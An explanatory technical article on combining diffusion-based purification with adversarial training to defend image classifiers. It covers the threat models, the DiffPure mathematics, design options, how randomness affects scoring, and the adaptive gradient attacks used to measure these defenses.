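# Combining Diffusion Purification with Adversarial Training

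## Adversarial training, diffusion purification and the places where they join

Adversarial training and diffusion purification both defend image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, against pictures altered to fool them. A classifier that labels nearly every photograph in a test set correctly can fail on nearly all of them after someone shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. In adversarial training, developers train the classifier on pictures they have altered in this way. Diffusion purification leaves the classifier unchanged and passes each incoming picture through a generative model, which adds random noise and then removes it, a process intended to remove the alteration too. Because one defense changes the classifier and the other changes its input, a defender can use both, and researchers have tried several ways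 of combining them.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is an ordinary image with true label $y$, the perturbation $\delta$ is small enough to leave the true label unchanged, and the classifier assigns $x'$ to some other class. An $\ell_\infty$ bound keeps $\delta$ small by limiting how much any single pixel value may change; a common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale that image files use to store brightness. An $\ell_2$ bound limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$ over the whole image, so an attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Some attacks fit neither description well. StAdv, for example, which recurs in this literature, warps the image slightly instead of recoloring it.

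A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the defense. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. Robust accuracy is an upper bound because a better attack could lower it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the most damaging perturbation.

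### Adversarial training

Mądry's group wrote the training problem as a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ for its answer to the altered image, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over labeled images, $L$ for the loss (which grows as the answer gets worse) and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of perturbations the threat model allows. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum.

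The inner step is an attack. For each training image it looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{k} + a\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x^{k}),\, y\big)\right)$$

The attack computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value by a fixed amount $a$ in the direction that raises the loss, moves anything that has left the allowed set back to its edge, and repeats. A one-step version that takes less compute is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The outer step is normal training, with the attacked image in place of the original. Because each update changes the classifier, perturbations that fooled it earlier may no longer do so, and the attack has to run again throughout training. This takes a lot of compute, which *NADD*, a 2026 purification paper, cites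 as an obstacle on large datasets such as ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

The loss has many local maxima as a function of the image, so PGD in the inner step might stop at a poor one and miss a far more damaging perturbation nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five sample images from two datasets. The end points were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD, and that a network trained against PGD should therefore withstand gradient attacks in general. Their best network for CIFAR-10, the standard test set of small color pictures in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they ran.

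Any assurance the formula gives covers only the perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. If the developers train against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255, a low training loss is evidence of robustness to those perturbations, but it does not guarantee robustness to warped images.

### Diffusion purification

Cleaning an image before classifying it is an older idea than diffusion models, and earlier purifiers used other kinds of generative network. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the version that most later work builds on. A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of Gaussian noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of noise to the suspect image and starts partway through the removal process, from that noisy image.

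The noising takes one calculation. Time $t$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise), and DiffPure stops at a chosen time $t^*$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

$x_a$ is the input image, $\epsilon$ is noise drawn independently from a standard normal distribution for each pixel value, and $\beta(s)$ is the schedule that sets how fast noise is added. As $t$ grows, $\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0, so the image fades and the noise gets stronger.

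The way back takes many calculations. DiffPure solves the equation

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[x + 2 s_\theta(x,t)\right]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

backward in time from $t^*$ to 0. The term $s_\theta(x,t)$ is the diffusion network's estimate of the score, the direction in pixel space in which a picture with that much noise becomes more probable. The term $d\bar{w}$ is fresh random noise, so two runs on the same picture give two slightly different results. Nie and colleagues used time steps of 0.001, which at $t^* = 0.1$ means 100 steps, each with a call to the network. The output then goes to an ordinary classifier. At no stage does anybody train anything on attacked images: the diffusion models were public checkpoints, made for generating pictures.

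That leaves $t^*$ as the main thing to choose. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much wipes out whatever made the picture a picture of a frog. The paper offers two theorems on the point. By the first, the distribution of clean images and the distribution of attacked images grow steadily more alike as noise comes in (their Kullback–Leibler divergence never increases). The second bounds the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}(0)$ and the clean one. With a probability that the user sets,

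$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \le \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha(t^*)}{\alpha(t^*)}} + \frac{C_2}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha(t^*)}$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation, $\alpha(t^*)$ is the same quantity as in the noising formula, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, which is the argument for keeping it small. But the first term never shrinks. Taken alone, this bound is lowest at $t^* = 0$, where no purification takes place at all. And the first theorem gives a direction without a rate. So neither result establishes that a particular $t^*$ removes a particular attack, and the case for DiffPure is an experimental one.

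The trade-off appears in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, increasing $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy under the weaker of the paper's two main attacks from 77.43% to 81.40%.

Carlini and colleagues purified images with one call to the diffusion network instead of a hundred steps, and found that standard classifiers were more accurate on these one-step estimates of the clean image than on the output of the full chain. They wanted a guarantee of robustness, which DiffPure does not provide. Using an off-the-shelf diffusion model and classifier, they classified 10,000 noised and denoised copies of each ImageNet image and counted the votes, which let them certify 71% accuracy against any perturbation of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.5.

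### How large the noise is

It helps to put the noise and the attack on one scale. DiffPure's CIFAR-10 model comes from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), where $\beta$ rises in a straight line from 0.1 at time 0 to 20 at time 1. At $t^* = 0.1$ the integral is

$$\int_0^{0.1} (0.1 + 19.9\,s)\,ds = 0.01 + 0.0995 = 0.1095$$

so $\alpha = e^{-0.1095} \approx 0.896$. The formula multiplies the picture by $\sqrt{0.896} \approx 0.947$ and the noise by $\sqrt{0.104} \approx 0.322$. Since the attacker's perturbation shrinks along with the picture, a fair comparison undoes the shrinking: $0.322 / 0.947 \approx 0.340$. This model stores pixel values between −1 and 1, as *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) records, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. Halving gives a standard deviation of about 0.170 per pixel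 value. (Without undoing the shrinking it would be 0.161.)

Under an attack bound of 8/255 (about 0.031), the attacker can change a pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. The typical noise on a pixel is about 43 steps, more than five times as large.

The noise hides the perturbation less well than that ratio makes it seem, because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel while the attacker coordinates all the changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a perturbation that uses the full bound on each has a Euclidean length of $0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. Along that direction the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.170, about a tenth as much. Someone who had both the clean image and the perturbation could easily tell whether a noised image contained the perturbation. The diffusion model has only what it has learned about how ordinary images look, so how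 much of the perturbation survives the reverse process has to be measured.

DiffPure's measured robustness depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Nie and colleagues took adversarial examples that had reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier without purification to 0% and ran them through DiffPure, which restored accuracy to 89.58%, about the same as on clean images. When they attacked the purifier and classifier together, averaging gradients over repeated random runs, accuracy was 70.64%. They also replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic equivalent, which hardly changed clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy to 39.86%. They suspect that less randomness makes the system more vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defense. The experiment does not show how much the random steps help by cleaning the image and how much they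 merely obstruct the attack.

### Why combine them

The usual argument for combining the two defenses is that each compensates for the other's weaknesses. Adversarial training's weaknesses are clear in the following comparison by Nie and colleagues, which uses a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages, and the adversarial training rows come from earlier work by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi.

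| Defense | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training on $\ell_2$ | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| DiffPure, $t^* = 0.125$ | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

Each trained classifier correctly classifies about half the images under the threat it was trained against. The one trained on warped images has almost no resistance to changes in pixel values, and those trained on pixel changes do poorly on warped images. Widening the set $\mathcal{S}$ helps somewhat but involves a tradeoff. Laidlaw's group trained against a broader threat based on perceptual similarity and reached 46.4% accuracy on StAdv but only 30.2% on $\ell_\infty$.

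In the table, DiffPure comes first in every column, including those for known attacks. This conflicts with the common view, stated by Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, that adversarial training defends better than purification against known attacks but generalizes badly, while purification generalizes to unseen attacks. Taken at face value, the results give a defender little reason to use adversarial training.

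The common form makes more sense given later results. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 that found diffusion purification less robust than the first papers had reported. If DiffPure's 70% is too high, purification may well have a weakness that adversarial training could offset. But the other two DiffPure entries are also upper bounds and may be too high as well, so the claim that purification generalizes also needs retesting. *DBLP* (2025), which proposes a faster purifier, still opens with that claim, and *NADD* (2026) repeats the complaint that adversarial training does poorly against unseen attacks.

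"Unseen" also means something different for the two defenses. Every attack is unseen for a purifier trained only on clean images, but choosing its noise level with a certain attack in mind gives the defense some information about that attack. Nie and colleagues used a noise level of $t^* = 0.1$ against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.075 against $\ell_2$ attacks of length 0.5, and 0.125 for the comparison above. These adjustments are modest, and all three columns of the table used the same value.

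Diffusion purification works with existing classifiers without retraining them, but it slows every prediction because the reverse process has to run each time. *DBLP* aims to solve this problem. Adversarial training requires heavy computation once, during training, and adds none at prediction time. A system that uses both methods has the heavier training and the slower predictions, so the extra robustness has to be large enough to justify them.

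### The ways to join them

The whole system computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the purifier, including its noising step, and $f$ is the classifier. An attacker who knows the whole system looks for a $\delta$ that makes $f(g(x+\delta))$ wrong. The min-max formula applies with little change. Designs differ in which parameters the outer step updates and whether the inner step attacks the full system or only part of it.

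The easiest option is to use an $f$ that has already been trained adversarially and keep both $f$ and $g$ frozen. The purifier can still be moved to any other classifier. Nie and colleagues tried this in the DiffPure paper and reported a gain. However, the attacks used in training targeted $f$ alone. The classifier was therefore not trained on purified images, and what is left of a perturbation after purification need not resemble anything in $\mathcal{S}$.

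Training $f$ on the outputs of $g$ addresses that mismatch. This trains only the classifier and keeps the purifier frozen. It can still be used with other classifiers, but each one needs to be trained on the purifier's outputs to get the same benefit. This approach predates diffusion purifiers. The AToP paper by Lin and colleagues traces it to 2019 work by Yang and coauthors, who placed a purifier before the classifier and adversarially trained only the classifier.

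AToP itself turns this around and trains $g$ against the errors of $f$. The classifier stays frozen, and the purifier's training loss gains a second term:

$$L_{g} = L_{\text{org}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{cls}}$$

The first term is the purifier's original loss, which rewards faithful and realistic restoration. The second is the classification loss of $f$ on attacked images purified by $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The purifier can still be placed in front of another classifier, because its input and output are both images. It is less certain that the added robustness transfers, because the training signal came from the mistakes of one particular $f$. Ryu and Choi (2022) trained both parts at once, but the AToP paper calls this time-intensive, and tuning the purifier and classifier to each other makes the purifier much less portable.

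This kind of training takes a lot of computation when $g$ is a diffusion model. At DiffPure's setting, computing one gradient for the attacker requires running a hundred reverse steps and then backpropagating through all of them, and adversarial training needs new attacks for every batch of images. The AToP experiments used other kinds of generative model for this reason. Lin, Tao and colleagues call retraining or fine-tuning a diffusion model in this way computationally prohibitive and propose training only a guide that steers $g$. The guide is a separate, smaller network whose gradient shifts the image at each reverse step toward a result that keeps the right class. The diffusion model and the final classifier stay frozen. Neither takes part in the guide's training, so the purifier and guide can be reused together with another classifier for the same classes.

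The guide's own training loss looks familiar:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\phi(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\delta} D\big(f_\phi(x), f_\phi(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The network $f_\phi$ should label clean images correctly, and the worst allowed perturbation should change its output as little as possible, as measured by the distance $D$. This is adversarial training of a classifier, but here the classifier is part of the purifier rather than applied after it. The inner step attacks only this guide network, which keeps the computation manageable. At test time, however, an attacker can target the guide, the diffusion model and the final classifier together.

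## What it means for the two defenses to add up

Whether purification and adversarial training add up is a question about four systems. Take a standard classifier $f_s$, a robust (adversarially trained) classifier $f_r$ of the same architecture, and one purifier $g$:

| | No purifier | With purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | $f_s(x)$ | $f_s(g(x))$ |
| Robust classifier | $f_r(x)$ | $f_r(g(x))$ |

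All four get the same test images and the same bound on the perturbation, but each needs its own attack. Leaving randomness aside for the moment, the robust accuracy of a system $h$ is

$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\,h(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \mathcal{S}\,\right]$$

The condition covers every allowed perturbation, so the evaluator has to run a separate adaptive attack on each system. Perturbations computed against $f_r$ alone and then fed to $f_r(g(x))$ show only whether the purifier removes attacks aimed at a different system. *LightPure* (2024) proposes a purifier fast enough for phones and reports that adding it to a robust classifier slightly improves robustness. But the attack was gray-box, meaning the attacker knew only part of the defense, so this result doesn't fill the bottom right cell. For the cells with a diffusion purifier, *ADBM* (2024) uses PGD with gradients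 computed through the whole purification process and averaged over many runs.

Measured robust accuracies are upper bounds on the true values, so the difference between two of them doesn't bound the true difference. A purifier can seem to help when it doesn't, because the attack works less well on systems that include one. *AID-Purifier* (2021) presents a small network as an add-on for adversarially trained classifiers and reports a robust accuracy of 52.65% on CIFAR-10. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) measured 49.3% for the classifier alone and, with an attack adapted to the add-on, 43.8% for the pair, so the add-on lowered robust accuracy by more than five points instead of raising it by about three.

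### Four possible results

The percentages in the next table are invented. They assume that the standard classifier alone scores 0% under attack, the robust classifier alone 50%, and the standard classifier behind the purifier 60%.

| Result for the combination | Invented $R(f_r \circ g)$ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Beats both parts | 68% | Each part contributes something the other lacks |
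| Equals the better part | 60% | Adversarial training added nothing to purification |
| Falls between the parts | 55% | The purifier helps the robust classifier, but a standard classifier would do better behind it |
| Falls below the robust classifier alone | 42% | The purifier does harm, and the defender should remove it |

The two defenses add up only in the case where the combination scores 68%. If the robust classifier scored 60% alone and the purifier 50%, a combination at 55% would be worse than the robust classifier alone, and the purifier would have to be dropped in that case too.

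Which defense is stronger depends on which measurement one accepts. DiffPure's 70.64% is higher than the 65.24% that Nie and colleagues list for the best robust classifier of the same architecture trained without extra data. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.83% for diffusion purification, which would put it below that classifier.

Croce and colleagues tested nine defenses that do extra computation at test time, none of them DiffPure, and found that some added no robustness to the classifier and some reduced it. One purifier had a reported accuracy of 79.2%, but under their attack it scored 66.6%, the same as its robust classifier scored without it. Four of the nine, including AID-Purifier, made a robust classifier weaker.

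The two parts' accuracies can't be added as gains over the standard classifier's 0%, because both parts classify some of the same images correctly. With the invented numbers, the sum would be 110%, so this overlap must include at least 10% of the images, and it could include as many as 50%. Even a device that picked the right part for every image would score anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on the overlap. Clean accuracy also limits robust accuracy, since a perturbation of zero is always allowed. If the combination misclassifies 15% of unattacked images, its robust accuracy can't exceed 85%.

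Nie and colleagues measured most of their robust accuracies on only 512 images. At a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about two points, so a gain of one or two points isn't enough to show that the combination beats the better of the two defenses alone.

### The argument for complementarity

Nie and colleagues call purification "orthogonal" to adversarial training, as does *LightPure*. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purifiers based on image compression, has a similar line: purification methods "should work independently" of any robustness in the classifier. One reading is only that a defender can install both, which is true. It doesn't follow that the benefits accumulate. For that one needs an argument, and the usual one goes roughly like this:

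1. The purifier shrinks the attack.
2. The robust classifier tolerates what remains.
3. So the combination tolerates more than either part alone.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack changes an image by 8 brightness steps, the purifier cuts that change to 5, a standard classifier tolerates 1, and a robust classifier tolerates 6. The robust classifier alone fails because 8 is more than 6, and the purifier with the standard classifier fails because 5 is more than 1. The purifier with the robust classifier succeeds because 5 is less than 6. If the defenses add up this way, the combination could correctly classify images that each defense gets wrong alone, which even the picking device above could not do.

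The picture leaves out whatever the purifier does to an image nobody has attacked. With the same random draws in both runs, the distance from the clean image to the purified one splits in two:

$$g(x+\delta) - x = \underbrace{\left[g(x) - x\right]}_{\text{the purifier's own change}} + \underbrace{\left[g(x+\delta) - g(x)\right]}_{\text{what is left of the attack}}$$

Suppose the attack is 5 steps, and the purifier cuts it to 3 but adds a change of up to 4 steps of its own. The robust classifier would have tolerated the original 5 steps without the purifier, but the total can now reach 7, so the guarantee no longer holds.

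A purifier does not necessarily shrink an attack, because it is also a network that an attacker can target. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests three older denoising networks, none of them diffusion models, in front of robust classifiers. One of those classifiers kept 43.29% accuracy under PGD by itself, but 27.35%, 13.71% and 7.86% behind the three denoisers when PGD targeted the whole system. Preprocessing also moved the attacked images farther from the clean originals, raising the average total absolute difference from 7.51 to 18.68.

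That distance combines both brackets, so it can't show by itself which one grew, but clean accuracy helps identify it. Clean accuracy was 82.38% without a denoiser and between 82.43% and 82.64% with one, so the denoisers' own changes did not harm the classifier, and the damage came from what the attacker made them do. A defender who checked only clean accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

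Diffusion purifiers may behave better because the noise they add is several times the attack bound and the attacker can't predict it. But that noise also forces the model to redraw fine detail, so the purifier itself changes the input more.

Adversarial training applies directly only if the sum of the two brackets stays within the bound used to train the classifier. With a diffusion purifier, it probably doesn't. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) reports an image-quality score for DiffPure on ImageNet that corresponds to a typical change of roughly 14 steps per pixel value, while Nie and colleagues allowed the attacker 4.

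The conclusion can still hold, because a classifier can be right about images outside its training bound. Even standard classifiers label about 89% of purified clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The changes a purifier makes on its own are large, but they aren't chosen to cause errors, so their size matters less than how far an attacker can steer them.

A defender could therefore restate the premise around $g(x)$ instead of $x$. The robust classifier then has to label the purified clean image correctly and tolerate small changes around it, and purification has to leave only a small part of the attack. This premise is more reasonable, but it assumes that purified images resemble the ones the classifier learned from. That may not hold because, as Chen and Lu note, developers usually train classifiers on images with shifted colors, rotations and other deliberate variations, but train diffusion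 models without them so that the output looks natural. A diffusion purifier then pulls an unusual but legitimate image toward its own training images, which may not be where the classifier is most reliable. Chen and Lu tested this only with attacks that ignore the purifier, so their results are evidence about the mismatch but not about robustness to an adaptive attacker.

Even if each defense improves robustness on its own, the purifier's benefit may depend on which classifier it is paired with. Gao, who studied defenses that randomly alter the input, describes a trade-off between robustness and invariance, where invariance means that the classifier gives the same answer however the input is randomly altered. If this is right, random alterations protect a classifier partly by changing its answers. A robust classifier whose answers changed less would then get less protection, and the combined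 gain would be smaller than the sum of the separate gains. This is speculative for diffusion purifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes a related theory, in which adding noise creates robustness by reducing invariance and denoising removes some of that robustness, but notes that theories of this kind lack substantial experimental support.

A comparison could also understate how well the combination can work if it keeps the noise level $t^*$ that is best for a standard classifier. In tests with a standard classifier, Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose and then fell as they increased $t^*$, peaking at 0.075 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 0.15 for StAdv. A robust classifier can perhaps cope with more leftover perturbation, in which case it would do best with less noise and a smaller change to the image.

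### A chain is not a vote

The combination $f_r(g(x))$ classifies only the purified image and never computes $f_r(x)$, so it doesn't get two chances at the right answer. Suppose the robust classifier $f_r$ would correctly label an attacked photograph "frog", but the purifier $g$ turns the photograph into an image that $f_r$ labels "deer". The system then outputs "deer", even though $f_r$ alone would have been right. This is how a combination can be less accurate than the robust classifier alone.

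To break the chain, the attacker needs one perturbation that makes the final answer wrong. The perturbation needn't fool the classifier before purification or look like an attack halfway through. Adding a stage helps if it leaves the attacker fewer such perturbations, but hurts if it gives the attacker a new component to exploit, as Zhou and colleagues' denoisers did.

In a vote, a correct answer from one member counts toward the result. *ATHENA* (2020) describes a defense in which each member applies its own transformation to the picture and classifies it with a model trained on pictures transformed the same way. The system can take the majority's answer, in which case the attacker has to fool many members with the same picture.

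Fooling several defenses at once is harder than fooling one, but how much harder depends on whether they fail on different inputs. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested a detector that classifies three versions of a picture (the original, one with fewer color levels and one with smoothing) and raises an alarm when the answers differ too much. They searched for single perturbations that made all three versions agree on a wrong class, and found that the detector was not much stronger than color reduction alone. They also combined three detectors designed independently by different researchers. Getting past all three took only slightly more distortion than getting past the strongest one. The paper suggests that this is because an adversarial example adapted to one defense often works on others.

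One of their tests put a crude purifier in front of a classifier by reducing CIFAR-10 pictures to three bits of color. This raised the average Euclidean length of a successful perturbation from 0.214 to 0.945. The attacker had to change the pictures more than four times as much, but the attack still succeeded on every image tested.

A defender can also use voting within purification by purifying the same picture several times, classifying each purified copy, and taking the majority answer, much as Carlini and colleagues did for their certificate. *DiffBreak* (2024) reports that this gives a partial gain in robustness. However, all the votes come from the same purifier and classifier, so a weakness they share can still make the majority wrong.

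### When the purifier is random

The definition of $R(h)$ assumed that a system either gets an attacked image right or gets it wrong. With a random purifier, the same attacked image can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Let $p$ be the probability that a run classifies it correctly. An evaluator can average over single runs, or can count an image as correct only if all of $N$ independent runs are correct:

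$$R_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[p\right], \qquad R_N = \mathbb{E}\left[p^N\right]$$

The two definitions can give very different accuracies. In another invented example, one system always gets 70% of the attacked images right and always gets the rest wrong. Its accuracy is 70% under either definition. A second system has $p = 0.7$ on every image. Its single-run accuracy is also 70%, but it has only a 2% chance of getting an image right on all eleven runs. If the defender instead takes a majority vote over eleven runs, and the attacker doesn't adjust to that, accuracy is 92%.

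This matters for the two-by-two comparison because usually only two of its four cells are random. A deterministic robust classifier with 60% accuracy stays at 60% however often the attacker tries. The second system is more accurate on single runs but much less accurate when any failed run counts. Adversarial training might also make answers more consistent from run to run without changing how many are right, a benefit that average accuracy wouldn't reflect.

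Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that any failed run should count against a defense when an attacker can easily repeat queries and needs only one success, for example by uploading the same file again and again. They call the attacker's advantage the "Nag Factor". They propose fixing the random seed, so that a picture always receives the same noise and repetition gains nothing, but this lets an attacker prepare for that noise. In their test, DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% when fully random. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from denoising. But 88% is far above what Nie and colleagues measured, so the attack may well have been too weak to show how much the randomness contributes.

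*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu et al., 2024) likewise finds that scoring a single run underestimates the risk from resubmitted images. *DiffBreak* (Kassis) agrees, but argues that scoring the worst of $N$ runs understates robustness, because one unlucky draw can decide the outcome. It prefers a majority vote. The disagreement is partly about the application. A system that lets people retry freely should be scored on its worst run, while one that purifies each image many times and votes before answering should be scored on that vote. In either case, the evaluator has to use the same rule in all four cells and design the attack to defeat the system as scored by that rule.

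## Attacks strong enough to measure a combined defense

A weak attack can make a harmful purifier look helpful, as happened with AID-Purifier. To see how large the error can be, write each measured accuracy as $\hat R(h) = R(h) + e(h)$, where $e(h)$ is the share of images that a better attack would have broken. The purifier's apparent contribution to a robust classifier is then

$$\hat R(f_r \circ g) - \hat R(f_r) = \big[R(f_r \circ g) - R(f_r)\big] + \big[e(f_r \circ g) - e(f_r)\big]$$

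Researchers built the standard attacks for classifiers like $f_r$, so $e(f_r)$ is probably small. A diffusion purifier runs many random steps, which makes it much harder to attack well. If the purifier actually lowers robust accuracy by 5 points, but a weak attack makes the combination's robust accuracy look 15 points too high, the evaluator will report a gain of 10 points.

Something similar happened with SODEF, a defense that adds a differential-equation layer to a classifier. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked it with AutoAttack at 8/255. The classifier kept 53.69% accuracy without SODEF. Adding SODEF raised this to 57.76% when they used the approximate gradients of the original evaluation, but lowered it to 49.28% when they used exact gradients and changed nothing else.

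### Getting a gradient through the purifier

With a purifier $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, the chain rule gives the gradient that PGD needs:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The gradient on the right, taken at the classifier's input, is easy to compute. Multiplying by $J_g$ is harder. This matrix describes how each value in the purified image changes with each value in the input. Backpropagation multiplies by it one layer at a time, but must keep every layer's intermediate results in memory, and DiffPure runs a large network 100 times. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 reverse steps on a 40 GB graphics card.

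BPDA avoids this problem by running the purifier normally and replacing $J_g$ with the identity matrix in the backward pass. In effect, the attacker finds a change to the purified image that would hurt the classifier and applies it to the input instead. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, this assumes that purification brings an attacked image close to clean data. But even when the purified image resembles the input, a change to the input can produce a quite different change in the purified image. If the purifier erases one pattern of changes and amplifies another, BPDA may keep applying the pattern that gets erased.

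Measured robust accuracy can differ by tens of percentage points depending on the attack. Lee and Kim measured 81.45% for DiffPure with a mid-sized classifier under BPDA, but 46.84% when the attack took gradients through the purifier. DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

BPDA can also mislead a designer choosing between two versions of the same purifier. GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, guides each reverse step to keep the result similar to the input image. Lee and Kim compared GDMP with and without this guidance, using two similarity measures, mean squared error and SSIM (which compares local structure). All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

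| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with EOT, gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| SSIM | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Guidance raises clean accuracy with no apparent loss of robustness in the first two columns. But the last column shows that it lowers robustness by up to 31 points, presumably because a purifier that stays close to an attacked image also preserves the attack.

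DiffPure's own evaluation used the adjoint method, which treats purification as a continuous process and gets the gradient by solving a second differential equation. This takes little memory and is exact in theory, but small errors from the numerical solver can spoil the gradient. With the same purifier, classifier and attack, Lee and Kim measured 74.38% using adjoint gradients.

The 46.84% came from their replacement, a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so the attacker builds a copy of the purifier with fewer, larger steps, backpropagates through it, and uses the resulting perturbation against the original. The gradient is exact for the copy, which differs slightly from the original.

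Checkpointing lets the attacker compute the gradient of the actual system without storing the network's internal activations. The attacker stores only the image between one reverse step and the next, then reruns each step during the backward pass to recover the activations that backpropagation needs. For CIFAR-10, 100 stored images of 3,072 four-byte values each take about 1.2 MB. The attack takes longer because each step runs twice.

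None of these methods deals with randomness. The gradient changes from run to run, and a step that works against one draw of noise may fail against the next. EOT averages over $N$ runs:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\big(f(g_i(x)), y\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the purifier with its $i$-th draw of noise. A small $N$ leaves the average noisy, and a large one multiplies the cost. *DiffBreak* blames some of the inflated results on evaluators who used too few samples, because standard attack software computed them one after another. Its own software computes them in parallel and can use up to 128 on CIFAR-10.

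### How DiffPure's score fell

*ADBM* collects the results of successive attacks on DiffPure, adds its own, and also proposes a retrained purifier. One earlier result comes from Huanran Chen and colleagues (2023), who used checkpointing but, according to *ADBM*, too few attack steps or EOT samples.

| Attack on DiffPure (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40 |
| Adjoint gradients, as first published | 71.29 |
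| Checkpointing, Huanran Chen and colleagues | 53.52 |
| Surrogate gradients, Lee and Kim | 51.13 |
| PGD, full gradients, 200 steps, 20 EOT samples, *ADBM* | 45.83 |

The defense is essentially the same in every row of the table, but its accuracy drops by more than 35 points from top to bottom. The rows don't match perfectly, though. *ADBM* reports the 81.40% with a higher clean accuracy than Nie and colleagues did, so the top row may be for a different classifier. Lee and Kim's 51.13% is for a larger classifier than their 46.84%, and that four-point difference is almost as big as the last drop in the table, so the choice of classifier also affects accuracy.

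For the last row, ADBM's developers attacked 512 random test images three times. Doubling the EOT samples to 40 gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.16%, both well within the spread between runs. This is good evidence that running the attack for longer wouldn't make it stronger, but a different kind of attack might still do better.

The test takes a lot of compute. For each image, 200 attack steps with 20 random runs each require 4,000 purifications, and at 100 reverse steps per purification, that means 400,000 calls to the diffusion network. *ADBM* reports that one purification takes 4.42 seconds on an Nvidia 3090 when images are processed one at a time. At that speed, the forward runs alone would take almost five hours per image, although evaluators can shorten this by running many in parallel.

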